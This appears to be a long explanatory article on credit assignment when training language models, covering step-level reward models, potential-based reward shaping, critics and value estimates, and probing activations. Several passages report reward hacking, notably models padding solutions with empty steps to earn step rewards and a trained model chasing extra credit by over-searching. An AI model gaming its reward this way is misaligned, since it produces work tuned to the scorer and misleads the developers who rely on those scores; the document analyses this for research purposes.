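People can label directly whether each step is sound. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a grade-school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained wrong information, or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Such labelling is slow and expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that it is hard to scale up in fields where annotators need expert knowledge.

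Programs can label promise by trying out what happens next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, some of whom worked at DeepSeek, had a model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. They defined two labels:

soft label = (number of right answers) / 8

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the value function, which here is the chance of success. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer on the hard label, which was more convenient but is very lenient. If the model succeeds from a step one time in ten, the step still gets a 1 in 57% of cases (1 − 0.9⁸), and if it succeeds half the time, the step almost always gets a 1. A wrong step can also get a 1 if the model later corrects it or reaches the right answer by luck.

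A model can be trained to score steps without anyone labelling them. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2024 with two copies of a model. They left one copy unchanged and trained the other to give right solutions a high probability, and wrong solutions a low one, relative to the first. A solution's score is the logarithm of the trained copy's probability divided by the unchanged copy's. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for each word, so each step has its own share of the score. Nobody checks the steps, however, so a high share may only mean that a passage resembles those in right solutions.

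*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that researchers used step labels for some time before anyone defined them precisely. It proposes a definition under which a solution reaches the right answer if all its steps are correct and a wrong answer if any step is incorrect. It follows that a step is correct if at least one solution containing it reaches the right answer, which is what the hard label tests for. But models often reach right answers despite incorrect steps. In the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues cite, 14% of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

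### Choosing among finished answers

Uesato and colleagues measured those hidden mistakes separately from wrong answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways, had it write 96 solutions to each test problem, and used a scorer to choose among them. For each method, annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers.

| Training | Scorer that chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
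|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers only | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome scorer | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training against the step scorer | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as imitation, but the reasoning behind them was wrong much more often. Once the model had learned from human solutions, the kind of scorer made little difference. The figures in the last column are uncertain by several points because the annotators often disagreed.

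The outcome scorer did well because, surprisingly, its judgments of individual steps agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. This is probably because the scorer can't predict a later mistake from a sound first half, so its best guess depends on whether it can detect a mistake already. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect may be specific to these simple problems.

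On harder problems, the step scorer had a clear advantage. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) collected 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They showed annotators wrong solutions that their current scorer had rated highly, because those revealed the most about its errors. In smaller experiments, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

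A model related to GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution that the step scorer ranked highest was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome scorer and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller experiment, the team trained scorers on identical solutions, using labels from the large step scorer instead of human annotators. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

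The step scorer also did better on recent school and competition exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and general maths, picking a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome scorer. But these were still exam questions with known answers, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautions that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond maths. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a later finding, from 2024, that even within maths, existing step scorers usually failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and did worse than language models that reviewed each step in words.

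### From choosing answers to training on the scores

Wang and colleagues used a step scorer as a reward for training the model that wrote the solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They started from Mistral-7B, a small open model that solved 28.6% of the problems in MATH, the collection of competition problems that Lightman and colleagues had also used. Training with a reward from an outcome scorer at the end of each solution raised this to 31.3%, and training with a reward after every step raised it to 33.0%. On grade-school problems, the same two methods raised the model's score from 77.9% to 81.8% and 84.1%, respectively.

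Just over a year later, DeepSeek trained R1 on outcome rewards instead. Its January 2025 report on the model lists process reward models among the approaches that had not worked, for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are hard to check, because models label them unreliably and people can't label enough of them. And a model trained against a learned scorer ends up exploiting it, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek's researchers still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computing.

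The first two reasons apply more strongly to research. It isn't obvious whether the biologist's pilot was one step or fifty, and for months no one could have told her that her script was wrong. Developers of newer methods have the same problem. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in detail for the survey, 32 explicitly deal with the difficulty of checking intermediate work. DeepSeek's third reason, reward hacking, can arise even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

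### Why padding pays

A model rewarded for each step that looks correct can raise its score by adding steps that make no progress. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each correct-looking step earns 0.1. The model can restate the problem, check that 2 + 2 = 4, and restate the problem again. Ten such steps earn as much as a right answer, and thirty earn three times as much. A more accurate scorer would still reward these steps, because they are correct.

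Padding a solution with empty steps raises its score only when the step scores are added up. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten empty steps at 0.99 each would lower a solution's score by about 10%. This discourages padding, but it also penalises long solutions that need their length. Wang and colleagues took the lowest step score when choosing among answers, so padding made no difference. Reinforcement learning, however, adds up the rewards along an attempt by default, so a scorer that works well for choosing answers can reward padding when used for training.

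The problem is older than language models. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent this in 1999. Their method, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how good the state is. A step from s to s′ earns only the change:

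F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential of the final state is 0. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, just as the biologist's estimates did, and leave

total = R − Φ(s₀)

Every attempt at the same problem starts from the same s₀, so the extra rewards change every total by the same amount and don't affect which attempt is best. If Φ is the true value function, each step's reward is exactly the prediction error from the biologist's project.

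Suppose a problem has a starting potential of 0.30, and writing the right equation raises it to 0.60. One attempt writes the equation and gives the right answer. Another writes the equation, restates it ten times and gives a wrong answer.

| | 0.1 per correct-looking step | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct attempt** | | |
| Equation | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| Right answer | 1.0 | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 |
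| Total | 1.1 | +0.70 |
| **Padded attempt** | | |
| Equation | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| Ten restatements | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 |
| Total | 1.1 | −0.30 |

The two attempts get the same score under the flat reward. When the reward is the change in potential, restating the equation earns nothing, and the totals differ by exactly 1, which is the difference in outcome. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewarding the change in potential never changes the best policy, and that any other form of step reward changes it in at least some environments.

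Their proof is easy to apply too broadly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping and lists them as harder to hack than outcome reward models. That holds for scorers whose rewards are changes in a potential. A method that rewards each step with its own score, as the training by Wang and colleagues appears to do, doesn't have the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on R, the true outcome, arriving at the end, so potentials can speed up learning but can't replace R.

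### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

Maths solutions at least have steps that people can call correct. An agent shopping online or searching the web can click on an unhelpful page and go straight back, so calling the click a mistake says little. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore score each action on two things. *Promise* is the chance of eventually succeeding after the action, and *progress* is the change in that chance since the previous action:

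progress = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. For example, an agent may have to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes it away from its target page, but the step is necessary.

Xi and colleagues trained the scorer with temporal-difference learning instead of running 16 extra attempts from every step. On a simulated shopping site, labelling by extra attempts took 1.9 times as much generated text and gave a slightly worse scorer. They used their scorer to guide a small model through the site, keeping the eight most promising attempts at each point and trying eight next actions for each. The model succeeded on 76% of tasks, compared with 57% when an outcome scorer guided the same search. They also report that reinforcement learning was steadier with their scorer than with others.

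The same experiments show that a wider search can do worse when it relies too much on a weak scorer. With the smallest model, the search guided by an outcome scorer succeeded on 19.5% of shopping tasks when it kept two attempts and tried two actions for each, but on only 8% when it kept eight and tried eight actions for each. A wider search should find more good attempts, but it also finds more bad ones that the scorer overrates. Xi and colleagues suggest that false positives or reward hacking caused similar declines in their other tests.

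### Keeping the final grade as an anchor

Researchers have since returned to step rewards for training, mostly in combination with the outcome reward. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained models to answer questions by searching through documents, sometimes over dozens of tool calls. They did not train a scorer. After each tool call, they gave everything the agent had found so far to a frozen copy of the original model and measured how likely that copy was to produce the correct answer. The credit for the tool call depends on how much of the remaining gap it closed:

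gap = 0.1 − (average log-probability of each token in the correct answer)

credit = log(gap before the call / gap after it)

Suppose a search reduces the gap from 4 to 2, a repeated search leaves it at 2, and opening a document reduces it to 1. The credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, which add up to log 4, or 1.39, however many times the agent repeats the search. Each call also gets a share of the credit for the next two, because a search often only lists links and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that, with this sharing, the total no longer depends only on the first and last gaps.

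They add this credit to the usual outcome-based credit, so the final check of the answer still counts. Their guarantee is weaker than the one from 1999, because they don't set the potential to 0 at the end. An agent can earn credit for gathering the right evidence and then give a wrong answer. This is partly intentional, since a failed attempt may contain good searches, but the step credit could in principle pull the model away from answering correctly.

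The weight of the step credit therefore matters. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 30.0% with outcome-only GRPO training and 35.6% with step credit added. When Tao and colleagues raised the weight of the step credit further, accuracy fell to 31.1%. When they spread credit over too many later calls, it fell to 28.9%, below outcome-only training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. The method also needs a short answer known in advance to measure the gap against, which the biologist does not have, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work for long or open-ended outputs.

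### Checklists and failed attempts

A different approach uses a checklist, or *rubric*, of things worth achieving along the way. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of a small model's early attempts at long tasks failed, and that 85.6% of its groups of attempts contained no success at all. When all the attempts in a group fail, GRPO gives them all zero credit, so the model learns nothing from them. But human annotators and a language-model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts were informative, for example because they made measurable progress on the task.

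Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics before training began. Some items reward finding relevant evidence, some reward completing a necessary part of the task, and some penalise actions that the environment can't carry out. One part of the reward counts an item every time an action meets it, so an agent could earn the same reward repeatedly. The other counts each item only the first time, so it equals the change in a potential, the total weight of the items met so far.

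The best mixture gave 80% of the weight to first-time rewards. Using only first-time rewards reduced success on a set of simulated household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%. It also removed the penalties for invalid actions, which could explain the drop, so the result doesn't show that rewarding repetition helps.

Checklists can also overstate progress. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then improve on both without getting better at the task. The rubric experiments avoided this by testing whether agents completed the task.

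### When step credit makes things worse

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the model help assign credit. When its record of a task grows too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered. Yin and colleagues then compare the citations across attempts at the same question. A turn cited only in successful attempts gets extra credit, a turn cited in both successful and failed attempts gets no extra credit, and a turn cited only in failed attempts gets extra blame if at least two of them cite it.

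An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 40.6% of 83 BrowseComp-Plus test questions, compared with 27.7% after outcome-only training. Part of the gain came from the summaries, since a method with summaries but no step credit reached 32.1%. When the researchers removed the extra blame for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5%. The padding problem appeared in this training run, as the model searched excessively and never learned to settle on an answer, probably because it had learned to pursue the extra credit.

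Results are most mixed for an earlier method called GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation). It looks for moments when several attempts reached the same situation and compares how each action turned out, without using a scorer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in 2026 tests.

| Method | Test and model | Outcome reward only | With step credit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
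| TRACE | Research questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 42.6 | Tao and colleagues |
| Rubrics | Household tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.9 | 92.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rubrics | Online shopping, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.4 | 78.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GiGPO | Household tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.9 | 86.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GiGPO | Online shopping, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71.4 | 65.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
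| GiGPO | Research questions, Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 | Yin and colleagues |
| GiGPO | Research questions, Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 | Yin and colleagues |
| GiGPO | General assistant questions (GAIA), Gemma 4 E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 | Yin and colleagues |

In the last row, the model scored lower after training with GiGPO than the 23.4% it scored before any training. With the 8-billion-parameter model on research questions, GiGPO cut the average attempt from 10.8 turns to 6.7, and the model didn't open a relevant document for any test question. Step credit had apparently taught it to stop searching too early, the opposite of padding. All the GiGPO results come from researchers who were promoting a rival method and may have tuned their own more carefully. Even so, the same kind of step credit helped in some settings and hurt in others, and nobody could have predicted which from the idea alone.

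### An outside marker

Most of these scores are more like a teacher's marks on each line of a proof, or a supervisor's comments on an experimental design, than the biologist's own feeling that something is wrong. In the work by Lightman and colleagues, the scores reflected the annotators' judgment. In the rubric method, they came from a list that another model had written in advance, and in TRACE they depended on an answer key. The citations in Self-Credit come closest to the biologist's feeling, because the model itself picks out the turns that mattered, but they had to be corrected against the results of other attempts.

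An outside expert can judge whether a research step is sound without waiting for the outcome. A supervisor could have told the biologist in her first month to test her script on films with known labels. But knowing that her steps were sound wouldn't tell her whether the protein works. To label how promising her pilot, control and debugging were, in the way Wang and colleagues labelled maths solutions, someone would have to finish the project eight times from each of those three points. At two projects a year, grading this one project would take 12 years.

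## Can a model learn to predict whether it will succeed?

Finishing a project eight times from the same point would show how likely the project was to succeed from there. A critic estimates that chance from projects that people finish only once. If 15 in every 100 projects that hit a failed control go on to succeed, a critic trained on enough of them can learn to give the next one a 0.15 chance of success.

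For a language model, the usual procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes many answers, and a program gives each one a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. The critic reads each answer up to a certain point and predicts R. It is usually a copy of the model with a new last layer, which outputs one number instead of the next word.
3. Training adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error, (V − R)², at every point of every answer.
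4. The credit for each step is R minus the critic's estimate just before that step. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely.

The critic trains only on ones and zeros, but it learns to output probabilities because the average squared error is smallest when its guess equals the average outcome. For the projects above, guessing 0.15 gives an average squared error of 0.128, while guessing 0.30 gives 0.150.

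In the biologist's project, the credit is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 for the pilot, 0.50 for the control, 0.85 for finding the bug and 0.55 for the replication. GRPO would give all four steps 0.80. The new numbers are still rough, since the control gets credit for a success that came much later. But over many projects, the average credit for a kind of step approaches its advantage over what she usually does at that point.

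### Noise and bias

A critic's estimate can be quite wrong without misleading the model on average. Suppose that after a failed control, the biologist checks her script half the time. She succeeds in 60% of the projects where she checks and 40% of those where she doesn't, so the correct estimate before she chooses is 0.50. The average credit is then +0.10 for checking and −0.10 for not checking. If a bad critic estimates 0.90, the averages are −0.30 and −0.50. Training can't make both options less likely, because their probabilities add up to 1. Only the gap between the two averages matters, and it is 0.20 with either estimate.

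The general proof has one line. The estimate b(s) contributes to the average update in proportion to

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the rate of change as training adjusts the model. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum's rate of change is 0, whatever b(s) is.

The bad estimate makes learning noisier. With an estimate of 0.50, each project's credit is +0.50 or −0.50. With 0.90, it is +0.10 or −0.90, and the biologist would need about two thirds more projects to average out the noise equally well.

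This changes if training relies on the critic's later estimates as well as the outcome. The credit for a step can be a weighted sum of prediction errors:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the credit is again R − V(sₜ). With λ = 0, the credit is only the change in the critic's estimate after one step. A learner can use this credit before the outcome is known, but errors in the critic's estimates then distort what it learns. Suppose the critic puts the biologist's chance of success at 0.30 after she checks her script and at 0.40 if she doesn't, although the true chances are 0.60 and 0.40. Training would teach her to stop checking, and more projects would only reinforce this unless the critic improved. The critic can likewise be trained on final rewards or partly on its own later estimates, in which case an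 error late in the project spreads to earlier points.

When answers are long, small changes in λ matter a lot. At 0.95, a common default, the final reward keeps only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens before the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard method with a critic, did much worse than GRPO on competition maths with λ at 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) later tested 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token answer with about 40% of the reward's weight. This worked clearly better than 1 on a collection of reasoning puzzles. Relying on the critic a little can therefore help, though comparing only 0.95 and 1 would miss this.

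### From Go to comparing whole answers

Value functions are best known for their success in board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) used one network to propose moves and a second, the value network, to predict who would win from a position. A tree search tried sequences of moves and used the value network, along with quick simulated games, to decide which sequences to explore further. AlphaZero (2017) then trained its network on the results of its own searches, which improved its later searches.

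Early reinforcement learning on language models also used critics. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, large-scale use began in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO. DeepSeek's GRPO, introduced in 2024, dropped the critic. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out a mismatch in GRPO, which estimates the advantage of the whole answer as a single action but applies that estimate to each token.

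DeepSeek's researchers made the change partly because a critic is usually about as big as the model it assesses, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. They also thought the critic's task was inherently hard, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning. Such a model often corrects itself, so a mistake in the first half of an answer may be a poor predictor of the final result. The biologist had the same problem after the failed control, because her forecast depended on whether she would find the bug.

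They also tried to copy AlphaZero more directly. They split answers into parts, used a value model to guide a tree search over them, and planned to train both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. According to their report, this failed for two reasons. First, a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than there are legal moves in Go. Limiting the number of continuations made the search manageable but could leave it stuck on poor answers. Second, the search depended on a value model that could judge small differences between steps. Such a model was hard to train, so repeated search and training did not produce the intended improvement. Patel raised the difficulty of learning such values in his interview with Sutskever, who thought the objection underestimated deep learning and expected value functions to prove useful.

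Tree search was later used in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a method that searches over partial answers and calculates a value for each one. But giving each part of an answer credit based on its own value, instead of coarser credit, raised average accuracy on six sets of maths problems only from 61.4% to 61.9%.

### How accurate were the critics?

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured a critic's accuracy directly. A language model can restart from any point in an answer given the text so far, so they had a 7-billion-parameter model finish its solutions to competition problems 256 times from each step. They took the share of right answers as the true value of that step and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share.

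The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often rated hopeless positions as good, and the reverse. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, even though there was less left to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings but had seen nothing similar to the later steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps at close to the chance rate.

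Yet by the usual test, this critic was good. The test is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's estimates account for:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across Kazemnejad and colleagues' tasks. A critic can score that highly without being able to judge individual steps. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognises which half a problem belongs to, and gives every step of the solution the same estimate, has an explained variance of 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81. This may have happened to some extent here, but they didn't test it. Similarly, a researcher who can tell easy questions from hard ones would make good forecasts on average, but these wouldn't help her choose her next experiment.

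Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine fresh attempts from each step, which they used to estimate the chance of success from that point. These estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time, and models trained on them solved more problems than models trained with PPO or GRPO. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but the models needed so many fewer rounds that they reached PPO's best accuracy in one third to two thirds of the time. The method only works for tasks that a model can easily restart from the middle, which rules out most laboratory work.

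Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *EVPO* that a critic reduces noise better than a group average exactly when its explained variance is above zero, meaning that its errors vary less than the true chances of success do from one point to another. If the biologist's projects always had a chance of success between 0.18 and 0.22, a forecaster who was typically off by 0.10 would be worse than one who always guessed 0.20. They calculated explained variance separately for each problem, so recognising easy problems doesn't raise it.

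On Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the critic's explained variance stayed low for roughly the first 150 training steps, and the model learned slowly. In another game, adding noise to a well-trained critic's estimates steadily lowered performance, and enough noise made it collapse. An unbiased method can therefore still fail in practice. The paper's method checks the explained variance in every batch and uses the critic only when that value is positive. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded at each method's best point in training.

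| Task | PPO (critic) | GRPO (group average) | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| Online shopping | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Competition maths | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each figure comes from only 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so the small difference between PPO and GRPO on maths means little. The critic's large lead on the other three tasks is more interesting because those tasks, like research, involve many moves with consequences in between. GRPO's reputation comes mainly from maths.

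### Critics that reason first

An ordinary critic reads the text so far and immediately outputs a number. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits what the critic can represent. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential operations in one pass. Theorists have constructed tasks in which computing the value of a position takes a long sequence of operations, and most believe that no network of fixed depth can do this in one pass. A model that writes out its reasoning first gets a new pass for every word. Because the theory covers only specially constructed tasks, it doesn't show whether ordinary maths problems are hard in this way.

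Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict whether an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model would succeed. They ran 16 continuations from each of 14,190 points in the model's answers and used the share that succeeded as the true value. The ordinary critics were about equally inaccurate at every size, and their accuracy varied a lot between training runs. Critics that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, improved as they got bigger, and varied much less.

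Shan and colleagues prompt these critics to assess how hard the problem is, infer the model's ability from its partial solution, look for progress, errors or confusion, and give a score from 0 to 10. They first trained the critic to imitate GPT-5's forecasts, then trained it on outcomes with a reward of 1 − (R − V)², where R is the outcome and V is the forecast. The final critic picked the better of two possible next steps 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic. With eight options, it found the best one 33% of the time, against 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. It was also more accurate on science questions, despite training only on maths.

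Better forecasts led to modestly better training. After 200 training steps, the model's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The gain over GRPO came mostly from two competition sets, and accuracy on MATH, the best-known set, barely changed. Shan and colleagues repeated the two comparison methods twice more, which gave averages of 50.9% for the ordinary critic and 50.0% for GRPO. They ran their own method only once, and it beat the best run with an ordinary critic by 0.7 points.

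They estimate that each round of training with the reasoning critic takes 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO and nearly four times as much as GRPO. They chose to test the strongest critic they could build, and calculate that having it judge longer passages at a time, or training it on fewer of its own forecasts, would reduce the compute considerably.

### Whose chances?

GPT-5 was much stronger than the model whose success it had to forecast, but its forecasts were poor. The table shows average squared errors. For the first column, the forecaster had the size and recent success rate of the model doing the work, for example 8 billion parameters and 29% of such problems solved.

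| Forecaster | With this information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, following instructions | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, untrained as a critic | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after also training on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

An error of 0.051 means that a forecast is typically off by about 0.23, and an error of 0.129 means it is off by about 0.36. Shan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's weakness to the fact that the value of a half-finished solution depends on the policy, meaning the model that will continue it. GPT-5 can see whether the solution is sound so far, but it must also predict whether this smaller model can finish it. Judging finished work doesn't require that prediction, which may be why strong models are better at grading answers than at forecasting them.

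The description of the model helped GPT-5 only a little. Training critics on the outcomes of the model's attempts helped much more, even without the description. On similar maths problems, an ordinary critic trained this way had an error of 0.067, about half of GPT-5's, although it couldn't reason before answering. GPT-5 had no such training and might have improved with it.

This experience also goes out of date, because a model improves during training. A critic has to keep learning, or it will predict the success of an earlier version of the model. A supervisor makes a similar mistake when she expects her student to finish an analysis in a week because she would have, or when she still thinks of him as a beginner.

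A value estimate can help train a model even if it comes from a different player. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play Sokoban and 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles. The model took three to six seconds per move, too long to estimate a position's value by letting it play on from there. Instead, they had a player that moves at random finish the game more than 1,000 times, which took under three seconds, and used the average score as the estimate. This improved training with both PPO and GRPO. The random player's scores are a very poor prediction of the model's, but a position that gives the random player room to survive is probably better for a good player too. The method wouldn't work for the biologist's project, because a researcher who acted at random would fail from every point and the estimates would all be 0.

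### Critics with the answer key

Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the model doesn't have, such as the correct answer, to make prediction easier. This doesn't let the model cheat, because the critic only supplies an estimate that training subtracts and the model never reads. The proof above still applies as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the model's next step, so the critic can use the answer to the problem but not the later part of the same attempt or its final score.

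They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in four settings with a group average, an ordinary critic and a "privileged" critic that had extra information. They compared the average reward over the last 50 training steps.

| Task | What the privileged critic received | Order at the end of training, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, one attempt each | The answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic (no group to average) |
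| Reasoning puzzles, eight attempts each | The answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group average |
| Predicting what a program takes in or puts out, four attempts each | The other three attempts and their scores | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku, four attempts each | The solved grid | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |

The privileged critic came first every time, and its explained variance was higher than the ordinary critic's in all four settings. Its lead over the ordinary critic was smallest on the puzzles with eight attempts and largest on Sudoku. The large lead on Sudoku makes sense because one wrong number can make the grid impossible to complete long before anyone notices. An ordinary critic nearly has to solve a half-filled grid to judge it, while a critic with the solution only has to compare the two.

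The comparison with the group average isn't quite fair, because both kinds of critic needed extra machines. The two critics used the same amount of computing, though, so the gap between them shows the value of the information. Venkatraman and colleagues averaged each result over two or three training runs, and they note that they tested only small models.

They also tried a critic without any answer key, whose estimate they mixed with the average of the other attempts in the group:

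b = (1 − ρ) × (average of the other attempts) + ρ × (critic's estimate)

The weight ρ starts at 0 and rises if the critic's estimates help predict outcomes. This method beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, matched it on the program task, and did worse on Sudoku.

### Forecasting a project nobody has solved

An answer key exists only for questions that someone has already answered. Developers could train a model on old research questions, using a critic that has the published results, then have it work on new ones without the critic. Whether the skill would carry over is unknown, because Venkatraman and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kinds of task. For a new question, the nearest substitute for an answer key is the kind of extra information used in the program task, namely other attempts and their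 outcomes. The biologist has something like this if other laboratories have tried to speed up wound healing with similar proteins.

Without such help, the Sudoku problem is worse for a critic that judges research. Whether the researcher's half-finished project will succeed depends mostly on whether the protein really closes wounds faster, which is what the project is meant to find out. An early forecast probably can't do much better than the success rate of similar projects, so it makes sense to mix the two estimates. This would suit people too, since the group's success rate predicted success better than personal feeling did in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment. A researcher could start from the record of comparable projects and give her own judgement more weight only as it proves accurate.

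Human and machine forecasts are about equally unimpressive where they can be compared. Students put pairs of algebra problems in the right order 70% of the time and pairs of insight problems 54% of the time, while critics picked the better of two next steps 71% or 60% of the time. But the students ranked whole problems before starting them, while the critics judged continuations of a single solution. Choosing the next step is closer to what a researcher needs in the middle of a project.

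People do have one advantage over GPT-5 in the forecasting experiment, which is that they are forecasting their own work. The biologist knows from experience whether she tends to find her bugs, and she can act on her forecast by checking the script or giving up. AlphaGo's value network guided its play in this way, but the critics in PPO and its successors are separate models that developers use only during training. A language model working on a problem doesn't receive the critic's estimate, so it can't use one to decide whether to continue unless its own activations already contain something similar.

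She also learned from the failed control in the week it happened, like the chess player in Sutskever's example. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that critics could eventually let a model learn from long attempts before they end. But their main experiments and those of Shan and colleagues used λ = 1, so the model received no credit for any step until the whole attempt had a score.

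## Do language models already represent how well they are doing?

To decide partway through a task whether to carry on, a model needs its own forecast of whether it will succeed. Developers don't usually train models to make this forecast, but a model might learn to anyway, because predicting text sometimes requires it. For example, a solution that has gone wrong is more likely to be followed by a correction than one that is going well.

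### Reading a signal and pushing on it

Researchers look for such a forecast in a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. One method is to train a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts something from the activations alone, such as whether the final answer will be right.

Researchers can also compare average activations. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) when an attempt was going well and (1, 2) when it was going badly. The difference, (2, −1), is a *direction* for going well. To score a new activation, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results, so (2, 0) scores 4 and (0, 2) scores −2.

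A model may make no use of the information that a probe finds. *Steering* tests whether it does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is working, and see whether its behaviour changes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction, and α is the strength of the push, which can be negative.

Studies of this kind often report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group, such as successful attempts, scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another, such as failed attempts. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

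### A direction for being on the right track

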